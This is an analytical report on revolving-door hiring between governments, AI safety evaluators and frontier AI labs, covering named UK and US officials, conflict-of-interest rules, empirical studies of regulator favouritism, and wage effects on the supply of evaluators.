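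With so few evaluators, a mistake in METR's methods or a political dispute could affect the assessments of several labs at once. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. If a government refused to trust METR for that reason, two of the largest labs would lose an evaluator that already knows their systems. Apollo and Transluce are too small to take over its work quickly.

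## Officials and donor-funded fellows who move between sectors

Embedded evaluators need new conflict-of-interest rules, but governments have for decades had such rules for politicians and officials who join companies. AI companies have recently hired several of these people, mostly for their knowledge of government rather than technical skill. Some technology investors have moved into government.

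These moves can cause two separate problems. One is a drain of capacity, where the employer a person leaves can do less without them. The other is a conflict of interest, where someone with a public duty has a private reason to favour a company, or a company gains unfair influence through someone it has hired. An AISI tester who leaves to teach at a university causes a drain but no conflict. A minister who owns shares in a company they regulate has a conflict, although the government has lost nobody.

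| Person | Public office | Other role | Formal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, announced October 2025 | No lobbying or advice on government contracts until July 2026 |
| George Osborne | UK chancellor, 2010–2016 | Head of OpenAI for Countries since January 2026 | None, because the two-year rules expired in 2018 |
| Matt Clifford | Chair of the research funder ARIA, with a final term to 6 November 2026 | Anthropic's head of international affairs since September 2026 | Recusal and confidentiality while in both jobs |
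| David Sacks | White House adviser on AI and crypto, January 2025 to March 2026 | Partner in a venture capital firm throughout | Sold some investments, received waivers for others |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House AI adviser until June 2026 | Planned a new AI policy institution | General federal rules |

### Sunak, Osborne and Clifford

Sunak launched AISI as prime minister and hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. When he wanted to advise Anthropic, he had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted former ministers' jobs at the time. In its *Advice Letter* (2025), the committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the role as a reward for his decisions in office. Sunak had met the company once, at a roundtable, and the government signed its agreements with Anthropic after he left office.

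The committee still imposed limits on Sunak for two years from his last day as prime minister. He could not lobby the UK government for Anthropic, initiate contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for government contracts or on policies he had shaped. He was also barred indefinitely from using privileged information.

Sunak said that Anthropic approached him after he stopped being leader of the opposition, and that his earlier career in finance and technology made the job a natural fit. He also said he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. Donating it removes most of the financial motive, but Anthropic gains just as much from his advice. Some of the understanding of world politics he offers must come from having been prime minister.

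ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft job set nearly identical conditions, even though Microsoft had much more business with the government, including an October 2024 agreement covering about £9 billion of public spending on its products over five years. The two-year limits on both jobs ended in July 2026. Parliament's ban on paid lobbying still applies to Sunak, but only while he is an MP.

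Sunak's former chief of staff, Lord Booth-Smith, joined Anthropic's external affairs team under similar terms. He could not approach the government on the company's behalf, but ACOBA's *Advice Letter* on his appointment allowed contact that the government initiated.

Osborne faced no such limits because he had left office more than nine years earlier. According to Ulea (2025), he runs a programme that helps governments expand their use of AI, and he described OpenAI as the "most exciting and promising company in the world right now". eWeek's *Ex-UK Chancellor Osborne Joins OpenAI* (2025) reported that he was due to start in London in January 2026. Anything confidential he learned as chancellor is probably out of date, but his contacts may still be useful. Neither his move nor Sunak's took staff from the government, since both men had already left it.

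Clifford's case was harder because he planned to hold a public post and a company job at the same time. He had advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, including AI.

The science minister, McDonald (2026), told MPs that officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA would prevent its information from being used to the company's advantage. Two days after the public announcement on 2 September, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest". Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage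 through recusal, and McDonald's reply gave no example.

Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September. He said he didn't want the Anthropic job to become a distraction, but the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Clifford said nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be accurate, because public criticism from a parliamentary committee can make a position untenable without anyone asking for a resignation.

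Clifford explained his move to Anthropic by saying that decisions about AI's impact "shouldn't be made by any one actor", according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He thought people everywhere should have a say in how their societies use the technology, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) is an opinion piece with a specific objection to the overlap. ARIA's chair can see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy, and Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups that year. There is no evidence that Clifford passed anything on. But recusal only keeps a person out of decisions, and it can't make them forget what they have read.

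Clifford had dealt with an earlier conflict of interest more simply, by selling his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). A person can sell shares and keep a public post, but has no similar way to resolve a conflict created by a full-time job.

The government kept Clifford on until 6 November while it looked for a successor. During those two months, ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. It could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, so the conflict also slightly limited what the public research funder could do.

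### The British rules and their gaps

The two-year limits on Sunak come from the government's Business Appointment Rules. Institute for Government's *Jobs after government* explains how they work for different people:

- Former ministers may not lobby the government for two years, and must seek advice on any job they want to take in that time. The adviser can recommend a delay, limits on the work or, exceptionally, that they turn the job down.
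- Permanent secretaries, who run government departments, normally wait three months before starting an outside job. They and directors general, the rank below, may not lobby for two years.
- Departments decide most cases below that level, unless the job raises a particular problem, such as an official having made regulatory decisions about the new employer.

ACOBA closed in October 2025 (ACOBA, 2025). The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now handles applications from former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles those from the most senior officials. The commission says that departments deal with the vast majority of applications themselves (*Advising on exits*, 2025). This is how DSIT came to set such different conditions for its two officials who joined Anthropic.

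The Civil Service Commission allowed a former official to join UKAI, a trade body for AI companies, but barred him from lobbying on its behalf until 5 November 2026, two years after he left government.

The main weakness is enforcement. ACOBA's advice had no legal force, and its former chair called it "toothless". Closing ACOBA changed who gives the advice but not the rules. The Civil Service Commission began consulting on reforms in June, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules* (2026). A month later, the Ethics and Integrity Commission urged the government to explore penalties for people who break the rules, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). In November, the Institute for Government's comment piece *Modernising post-government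 employment rules is long overdue* still called for reform.

The rules also cover only some kinds of influence. A former official who may not lobby can still explain to new colleagues how a department makes decisions, as long as they don't use privileged information. After the two-year ban ends, former officials who lobby for their own employer don't have to join Britain's statutory lobbying register, which lists only consultants who lobby for clients. Osborne and Clifford, for example, would not have to register to lobby for their employers. *‘Coining it in the City’* (Shone, 2026) reports that experts also see loopholes for the advisory firms that former aides to Keir Starmer have set up.

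AI companies and their critics increasingly want ministers' attention. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counts 42 AI-related lobbying contacts with British and Scottish politicians in 2022, and about eleven times as many in 2025. Much of that increase would have happened even if nobody had moved between government and other sectors, because AI became far more important to governments. But the increase makes people who know ministers personally more valuable to hire.

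### The American rules

Three federal laws are the main rules governing these moves in the United States. The first, section 207 of the criminal code, applies after people leave government. They may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract, case or similar matter that they worked on substantially. Senior officials also may not try to influence their old department on anyone's behalf for a year, or two years for the most senior. But section 207 generally lets them join any company immediately and advise it behind the scenes.

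Section 208 bars current officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. Section 209 stops most officials from accepting outside pay for their government work.

These laws leave AI companies free to seek advice from former officials. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a council of eleven former senators and senior officials to help it find national security uses for its models (Anthropic, 2025). OpenAI hired Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, in June 2026. According to openDemocracy, Ball was surprised when people began to treat his online comments as OpenAI's views. Even if his opinions have not changed, readers now have to consider whether he would publish one that hurt his employer.

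Stricter rules on former staff can make it harder for government to hire experts. Until September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, required some former staff to get clearance before working on certain matters. In its *Rules of Practice* (2026), the FTC says its extra restrictions had "chilled" the recruitment of economists and technologists, who could work elsewhere in government without facing them. It also argues that clearance could protect people who had broken section 207, because they could cite the agency's approval in their defence.

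The FTC doesn't say how many recruits it lost, and an agency has its own reasons to want fewer restrictions on its staff. Still, such restrictions could plausibly deter AI specialists, who have many other offers. A long cooling-off period would hurt someone whose technical knowledge goes out of date in months more than it would hurt an economist who studies mergers.

### Sacks and Krishnan

David Sacks kept his job as a partner in the venture capital firm Craft Ventures while advising Trump on AI and crypto. He could do both because he was a special government employee, a category for temporary experts who are exempt from some ethics rules, including the ban on outside pay. They may work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365-day period.

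Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold around $200 million of crypto-related assets, and he was also selling holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta, according to Axios (2025). But he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The White House gave him waivers for conflicts that remained.

The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the crypto waiver as covering "particular matters of general applicability", which are broadly decisions that affect a whole industry rather than a single named company. An adviser on crypto policy spends much of his time on such decisions. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics, described the waivers to NPR as "sham ethics waivers" that lacked any rigorous analysis.

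Waivers are routine for temporary experts, and a government that wants experienced investors will usually have to accept people with investments. The figure of 400 doesn't show how much Sacks stood to gain, because many of the stakes could be small and most technology firms now have some tie to AI. Outsiders couldn't work out the amount because the White House had not published his financial disclosure form, an omission criticized in a 2025 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

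Eight members of Congress also questioned whether Sacks had stayed within his 130-day limit. In a September 2025 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), they noted that 167 business days had passed since the inauguration. That doesn't show he broke the limit, because Craft Ventures said he was dividing each week between Washington and Silicon Valley, and an even split would put him in Washington for about 84 of those days. But any day with more than trivial government work counts toward the limit, including one spent answering White House emails from California.

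Sacks reached the time limit on his job and stepped down in March 2026, telling Bloomberg that he had "used up" his time, according to DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*. He kept his access to the president as the new co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Reuters reported the same day that he said he could make recommendations there on subjects beyond AI.

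Within weeks, the same administration dropped Collin Burns as its chief tester at CAISI, reportedly because he had once worked at Anthropic. It had accepted a main AI adviser who still invested in AI firms.

Sriram Krishnan, who had helped Sacks design the administration's AI policy, announced in June that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, but wrote that he wanted to help "tackle some of the large challenges facing America" related to AI, according to *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (South China Morning Post, 2026). *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was leaving to start an outside institution for AI policy.

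Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, also planned to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes his departure as a further loss of technical expertise while officials were disputing who should handle the risks of Anthropic's models. These departures reduced the government's capacity but created no obvious conflict of interest. Krishnan's new institution could create one, depending on who funds it.

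Sacks brought knowledge of the industry into government, which probably made it more capable, but the public had to trust that his investments weren't influencing his advice.

### Borrowing staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Agencies can also bring in outsiders who stay on another organisation's payroll. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a state or local government, or an eligible nonprofit. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended for up to two more. The borrowed person works under federal supervision and keeps a job to return to. The agency and the home employer agree on how to share the cost.

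Ben Buchanan ran a programme on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) before joining the Biden White House. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, had moved to the White House in March 2021 and recruited him to work on AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

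The dispute is about CSET's main funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its income. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that AI fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside and using it to weaken their competitors. The Examiner's main example is Buchanan's work on limiting exports of advanced chips to China, because Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

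Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He said he had spent his whole career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and make the technology safe. He pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts.

The payment arrangement gives little support to Cruz's charge. The government reimbursed Georgetown, so taxpayers ultimately paid for Buchanan's work at the White House. The Examiner also reports no personal stake in Anthropic for Buchanan or Matheny, whereas Sacks and his firm owned AI investments. Anthropic's support for export controls in 2025 came after Buchanan had worked on them, and many people unconnected to the company support the controls for military reasons.

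Cruz has a better point about how people get chosen. Open Philanthropy's grants helped to build the centre where Buchanan and Matheny worked, and that centre had AI experts when the White House needed them. A donor can influence policy in this way without giving anyone instructions, by paying for the research and careers of people who already share its concerns, especially when few other funders support AI policy experts.

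This kind of influence is common in Washington, where donors of all political views fund think tanks partly so that their experts will be ready for government jobs. It matters more in AI safety because one funder has supported so much of the field. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer profits personally if the shares rise, but the charity would have more to give away.

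### Fellowships

Fellowships can involve donors more directly, because an outside body may cover the whole cost. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. It recruits people who know about AI and other emerging technologies, trains them in how government works, and helps place them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for committees in both houses of Congress.

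Donor-funded fellows appeal to congressional offices, which have small fixed budgets and can't come close to matching lab salaries. A fellow costs the office almost nothing and can explain to a legislator what a safety test measures or why a company's proposed definition would exempt its own models. Horizon's training also helps fill the gap that MATS found in technical candidates' knowledge of government.

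The strongest objection to donor-funded fellows is that their views can displace others. An office that would never hire a specialist in catastrophic AI risk may accept one at no cost, and then hear more about that risk than about AI's effects on jobs or privacy. The fellow reports to the host office but may hope for a later job with an organisation that the same donor supports. These influences can affect which subjects a legislator considers even if everyone acts in good faith.

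Without the fellows, many offices would depend more on companies' lobbyists, who also offer free expertise but have a much clearer financial interest. Some fellows would otherwise have worked for METR, AISI or an advocacy group, so placing them in these offices moves expertise from one organisation that serves the public to another. Others might have joined a lab, in which case the government has gained someone it could not have afforded to hire.

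Offices can reduce the risk of donor influence by choosing fellows themselves, publishing who pays them and keeping them away from decisions that affect the funder's investments. Full reimbursement, as in Buchanan's case, means the donor does not subsidize the work itself. A larger public budget for technical staff would go further, because offices could hire specialists whom no donor had selected or trained.

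## Bank supervisors, patent examiners and credit analysts: measured effects of the revolving door

Cooling-off rules assume that the hope of a job changes how people treat a possible employer. There are too few AI evaluators, and they have been working for too short a time, for a reliable statistical test of this assumption. Economists have tested it on bank supervisors, patent examiners and credit analysts because there is much more data on their careers and decisions.

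Most of this research concerns two rival hypotheses. The quid pro quo hypothesis is that overseers go easy on firms that might hire them, with or without an explicit deal. The human-capital hypothesis is that firms want people who know the rules and do good work, which gives overseers hoping for a job a reason to be thorough, or even tough. Zheng's *The revolving door* describes a growing number of studies with no conclusive sign of leniency, or with signs that the revolving door makes regulators more aggressive. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang's *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (2024) suggests that senior regulators enforce rules actively to show future employers their competence.

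One variant of the human-capital hypothesis is called regulatory schooling. If a bank pays former supervisors for understanding complicated rules, supervisors have a reason to favour rules that are more complicated than necessary.

Both hypotheses can be true of the same person, who might be strict with nine firms and soft on a tenth that is about to offer a job. A study that can't match people's decisions to their next employers will probably miss the soft treatment.

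### Bank supervisors

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 CVs from a professional networking site, all belonging to people who had worked for an American banking regulator. For each year from 1988 to 2013, they recorded whether a person worked for a regulator or in the private sector. They compared moves between the two with the number of severe enforcement orders, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice, that the person's agency had issued in the same state and year.

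Lucca and colleagues found that slightly more bank supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was harsh, whereas few would be expected to leave at those times if they were trading leniency for jobs. The number of people joining the regulators also rose, by about six times as much as the number leaving. The pattern held when they compared different states in the same year, so the national economy can't explain it.

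This is weak evidence against favouritism, because the data don't show how a supervisor treated the bank that later hired them. If one supervisor in ten spared a future employer, the state's total would still look strict. Banks under heavy enforcement also need people who understand it, which could raise demand for former supervisors even if some had done favours. About 60% of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, which employs many people who never examine a bank. Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve".

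The figures on how long people stay are more solid. Staff with a postgraduate degree spent about two years less in regulation than others, a large gap given the median stay of six years. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, but only 64% of those who started in 2008 did. Regulators were therefore losing capacity, whether or not they were also losing independence. The senior AISI recruits on 24-month appointments won't reach three years unless AISI extends their terms.

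### Financial firms that hire former regulators

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied what happens to a firm after it hires a former regulator, using the job histories of financial executives from 2001 to 2015. Over that period, the number of top executives per firm with regulatory experience rose by 24%.

When a firm announced such a hire, its shares beat the rest of the industry by 0.6% on average. On its own, this gain is consistent with either hypothesis, since investors might have valued the new executive's expertise or expected favours from former colleagues.

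The changes that followed fit the human-capital hypothesis better. According to *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, a firm's share-price volatility not due to the wider market fell in the following quarter by about 7.5% of its average level. Firms also reduced their debt relative to their assets, partly by paying lower dividends. A firm that had bought protection from its regulator would more likely have taken extra risks.

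The fall in risk didn't appear when a firm hired someone without regulatory experience, or someone from an agency that didn't regulate it. This suggests that knowledge of the firm's own regulator mattered. But the hire may not have caused the fall in risk. A firm might hire a former official to help it become safer after its regulator has pressed it to do so, and Shive and Forster think this is often why firms make these hires.

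The study found little sign of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. But it covered only public actions, and much of bank supervision is confidential, including the ratings examiners give banks. Blatant favours are therefore unlikely, but the study can't rule out a generous private rating. It also provides little evidence on how the people hired had behaved while still regulators.

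### Patent examiners

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched about 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and the examiners to their later employers. Nearly all the employers were law firms that file applications for inventors, rather than the companies whose inventions the examiners had judged. Each letter about an application names both the law firm and the examiner.

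In simplified form, their model is

grant = aᵢ + fⱼ + yₜ + β × (firm j later hires examiner i) + error

where grant is 1 if the examiner allows the patent and 0 if the applicant abandons it. The fixed effects aᵢ, fⱼ and yₜ absorb how generous the examiner is in general, how well the firm usually does, and differences between years. What remains, β, is the extra generosity of an examiner towards a future employer. It came to 8.5 percentage points with all these controls and up to 11.9 points with fewer. In relative terms, examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

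There could be an innocent explanation. An examiner who happened to receive good applications from one firm might approve them, come to admire the firm and apply for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann have several reasons to doubt that this explains the whole effect:

- The office assigns applications more or less at random within small specialist units, so examiners can't easily pick the best ones from a favoured firm.
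- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their eventual employer. Those firms never hired them but could have done.
- The effect averaged 7.4 points in years when private employers were adding few jobs and 16 points in years of strong hiring.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, where many people would like to live. Examiners who stayed at the patent office were not.

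Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* describes research in which credit analysts who had moved away from their home state rated its bonds more generously. Kimberly Cornaggia, one of the researchers, attributes this to fond memories rather than career plans. But fond memories should affect examiners who stay as much as those who leave, so comparing the two groups helps to answer this objection.

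The favoured patents also received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners had let weaker inventions through. But the patents that the same examiners granted to other firms received 6–9% more citations than patents granted by their colleagues. The examiners who left may have been better than average, except when a job was at stake.

Tabakovic and Wollmann can't tell whether examiners are making explicit bargains or are just in the habit of not annoying people who might be useful later, though they think the habit is more likely. They don't recommend banning these moves on this evidence alone. A ban might discourage able people from joining the patent office or remove a reason for examiners to work hard, and their data don't show whether those losses would outweigh the gain.

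### Credit analysts

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and their analysts sometimes go to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compares these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies, which often rate the same companies. If a company's finances improve, every agency should raise its rating, so it looks like favouritism when only the analyst who is about to join the company becomes more generous.

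One study found that credit analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs but didn't inflate the ratings of other companies. The average inflation was between 0.18 and 0.23 of a notch (one step on the rating scale), according to Chicago Booth, which is equivalent to rating about one company in five a full step too high. The inflated ratings also became less informative, judged against market measures of credit quality.

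The comparison can't show why analysts became more generous. An analyst who honestly thinks well of a company will rate it highly and may also want to work there, and the company will prefer to hire someone who admires it. Ben Lourie, who found a similar pattern among analysts who recommend shares, also questioned why a company would hire an analyst who wasn't bullish.

Some of the best support for the human-capital hypothesis comes from credit analysts who move to investment banks. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings. It measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating. More accurate analysts were considerably more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank.

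Kempf also tested whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts more careful. She compared each analyst's work during periods when banks were hiring more and less, and when colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year were leaving for banks. An increase of one standard deviation in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38–44%.

Even so, analysts who were optimistic about a bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank. According to ProMarket, Kempf argues that analysts rarely rate a future employer before they move. Her results therefore support both hypotheses, because job prospects improved the analysts' work overall but may have made a small part of it worse.

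The same pattern appears among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law. Those who left for private law firms had won tougher settlements than their colleagues. But they may have chosen cases that were easy to win, and there is no public data on how the SEC assigns cases.

Hiring rating analysts can also affect ratings after they change jobs. *Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities* reports that companies that employed more former rating analysts were more likely to get inflated ratings on new securities. These analysts may know how to design a security that scores well, or they may still have friends at the agency. A lab that hires an evaluator could likewise benefit from that person's knowledge or contacts.

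The patent and credit studies, which match examiners' and analysts' decisions to their next employers, all show signs of favouritism. Lucca and colleagues and Shive and Forster couldn't make that match, so their failure to find favouritism doesn't contradict the other studies. Most likely, the revolving door attracts good people and makes them work harder, but also makes some of them more lenient towards the firm they hope to join.

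### How far this carries over to AI

The effects of the revolving door probably vary a great deal between fields. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that whether it is desirable can depend on the agency. AI evaluation differs from the patent office in several ways that could make favouritism stronger or weaker.

| | Patent examiners | AI evaluators | Likely effect on favouritism in AI |
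|---|---|---|---|
| Possible employers | Many law firms | A few frontier labs | Stronger |
| Formal power | Can refuse a patent | Can't refuse a release | Weaker for individuals, stronger for organisations |
| Who decides | Mostly one examiner | Usually a team | Weaker |
| Pay before and after | About $104,000, then up to $160,000 | Up to $195,000 at AISI, then possibly millions | Stronger |
| Belief in the mission | Probably a minor factor | Often the reason for taking the job | Uncertain |

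Favouritism should be more common when evaluators have few possible employers. Only 13% of the Moody's analysts in Kempf's study joined a bank whose deals they had personally rated. Such moves could be normal in AI, because METR has worked with five of the main American AI developers, so almost any lab that hired one of its evaluators would be one that METR had assessed.

Kempf suggests that barring credit analysts from joining firms they have recently rated would do less harm than a broad ban, because they could still work hard in the hope of joining another bank. This solution would be harder to apply in AI safety. For someone at METR, the narrower rule could exclude most frontier labs, depending on whether it covered everything METR had assessed or only that person's own assessments.

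AI evaluators can do less for a prospective employer than patent examiners can. A lab can release a model without their approval, and several colleagues usually write each report, so one person can't easily soften it unnoticed. But the whole organisation may be lenient for fear of losing access to a lab's models, even if nobody there wants a job at the lab. Tabakovic and Wollmann's method would miss this leniency, because if every evaluator were equally lenient towards one lab, the firm effect fⱼ would absorb it and β, the extra leniency towards a future employer, would be zero.

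The pay gap is much larger in AI. A patent examiner who becomes a lawyer at a firm might earn 50% more, whereas an AISI researcher who joins a lab could earn ten times as much. Frontier labs are also hiring quickly, and patent examiners were about twice as lenient in strong hiring years as in weak ones. Larger rewards should therefore increase favouritism, although Kempf's evidence suggests they should also make evaluators work harder.

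Many experienced evaluators have already passed up a lab's pay, so they probably care less about money than a typical patent examiner, whom the patent office usually hires straight from university. The risk seems greatest among junior staff who see evaluation as a route into a lab, and among anyone who has started talking to a lab about a job.

Hard work may also benefit the public less in AI evaluation than in credit ratings. Under the human-capital hypothesis, evaluators have a reason to look for serious flaws in a lab's model, because finding one can impress the lab. But the lab benefits most if it learns about the flaw privately, so the hypothesis doesn't necessarily give evaluators a reason to publish what they find.

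A shared belief in the mission also has mixed effects. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has a strong reason not to hide a dangerous result in exchange for a job. But the same person may believe one lab is more responsible than its rivals and judge it leniently without expecting anything in return.

Research on SEC accountants shows that loyalty to a former employer can weaken oversight even when they have no financial stake in the firm and no continuing relationship with it. An SEC accountant who once worked for the auditing firm Deloitte, for example, is less likely to notice an error in a company's accounts if Deloitte audited them, according to Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* The bias faded as the accountants gained several years of experience at the SEC.

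This matters for AISI and METR, which have both hired people from labs. A cooling-off period after an evaluator leaves does not address loyalties from an earlier job. Keeping new recruits away from their former employer's models would help, but it would also waste some of the knowledge AISI or METR hired them for. If the bias takes years to fade, a researcher on a two-year contract may leave before it has faded.

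### What data on AI evaluators would show

To test for favouritism among AI evaluators, researchers would need to know who made each judgement and what that person concluded before colleagues edited the report. They would also need a second opinion on the same model, and the date when the evaluator first discussed a job with a lab. They could then calculate

favouritism = (second opinion − evaluator's score, for the future employer's models) − (the same gap for other labs' models)

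where a higher score means more risk. Suppose an evaluator gives a future employer's model 4 out of 10 when another team gives it 6, but agrees with that team about every other lab. The favouritism is then 2 points. Subtracting the gap for other labs matters because some evaluators are simply less worried than others.

A second opinion can be wrong, so researchers should also check what was discovered after release. If outsiders soon found a dangerous ability that the evaluator had reported as absent, that would count against the original judgement, much as later corrections did at Moody's.

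The biggest obstacle to measuring this bias among AI evaluators is the small number of cases. Suppose evaluators normally pass 65% of the safeguards they examine, and the true bias is 8.5 percentage points, as at the patent office. A study would need about 460 independent judgements of future employers and another 460 of other labs to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual significance level. METR has about 25 technical staff, and only some of them will ever join a lab. Evaluation organisations would probably have to pool their records for years to collect enough judgements.

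Randomly assigning staff to labs would make even a small sample more useful, because nobody could choose to assess the lab they liked best. An evaluator could draw lots among its qualified staff, but the results could still be biased if labs kept a say in who assesses them, as OpenAI has with Transluce.

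## When a hire by one group weakens another: the cases compared

A hire can weaken the group that loses someone even if no one grants any favours. The damage depends on how much it now costs to employ the remaining staff and on who takes over the job. The two calculations in this section use assumed inputs to illustrate how these effects work, not to measure them.

### The price effect

When labs spend more on safety staff, some of the money brings new people into the field and the rest raises the pay of people who would have worked in it anyway. The split depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of people rises when pay rises by 1%. A simple model is

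L = kW^e

where L is the number of people, W is their pay, e is the elasticity and k is a constant that sets the size of the field. Total spending is W × L, or kW^(1+e). If spending doubles, pay rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1+e)) and headcount by a factor of 2^(e/(1+e)).

With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the spending raises headcount by only 12% and pay by 78%. An institute that must pay the new rate from a flat budget can afford 44% fewer people.

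In a hypothetical field, 80 people work at labs and 20 at outside groups, all on the same pay. If the labs do all the extra spending, they end up with about 101 people and the outside groups with 11. Of the labs' 21 additional people, 12 are new to the field and nine come from the outside groups, which can lose them even if no lab targets evaluators.

People can retrain if they have time, so the elasticity should be higher over several years.

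| Elasticity | Total headcount | Pay | Staff a flat budget can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | +5% | +91% | −48% |
| 0.2 | +12% | +78% | −44% |
| 1 | +41% | +41% | −29% |
| 3 | +68% | +19% | −16% |

At an elasticity of 1, the labs in the example gain 47 people, and only about six of them come from outside groups.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the number of AI safety researchers grows when pay rises. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) estimates something similar for American inventors. When the average market value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by 0.14%. This response fell from 0.17% in 1970–1995 to 0.07% in 1996–2019. Patent value is a rough stand-in for pay. The figure for AI safety may be higher, because many AI engineers could probably move into safety work faster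 than a chemist could move into electronics.

Elasticity must also differ between junior and senior staff. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the field's writing on hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. There is no comparable pool of people who can direct research, so the low elasticities in the table fit senior staff better.

Using US survey data on scientists' wages, Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a significant part of any increase in government research funding went into higher wages. This happened because most research spending is salaries and the supply of scientists responds little to pay. The effect was particularly strong in professions tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the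 effectiveness of research spending may be 30–50% too high.

*Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article that discusses the study, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, didn't get these rises. This makes it more likely that defence money caused the rises, since a general increase in engineers' pay would have reached these engineers too.

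Companies without government money also had to pay their scientists more, so Goolsbee argued that public funding crowded out private invention. In AI safety, company money instead raises costs for public bodies and nonprofits. The mechanism should be the same, but the size of the effect may differ because Goolsbee studied whole professions, while AI safety is a field of about a thousand people.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also describe a deliberate version of this, in which established firms hire researchers partly to raise wage costs for potential rivals. There is no evidence that labs hire safety staff to make evaluators more expensive, and that motive fits labs poorly because METR doesn't sell a competing model. But the harm to METR is the same whatever the motive.

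Groups outside the labs also compete with one another for researchers. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2026) announced in an open letter to lab staff that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. If LawZero spends much of that on experienced researchers, some will come from labs, but others may come from AISI, METR or universities.

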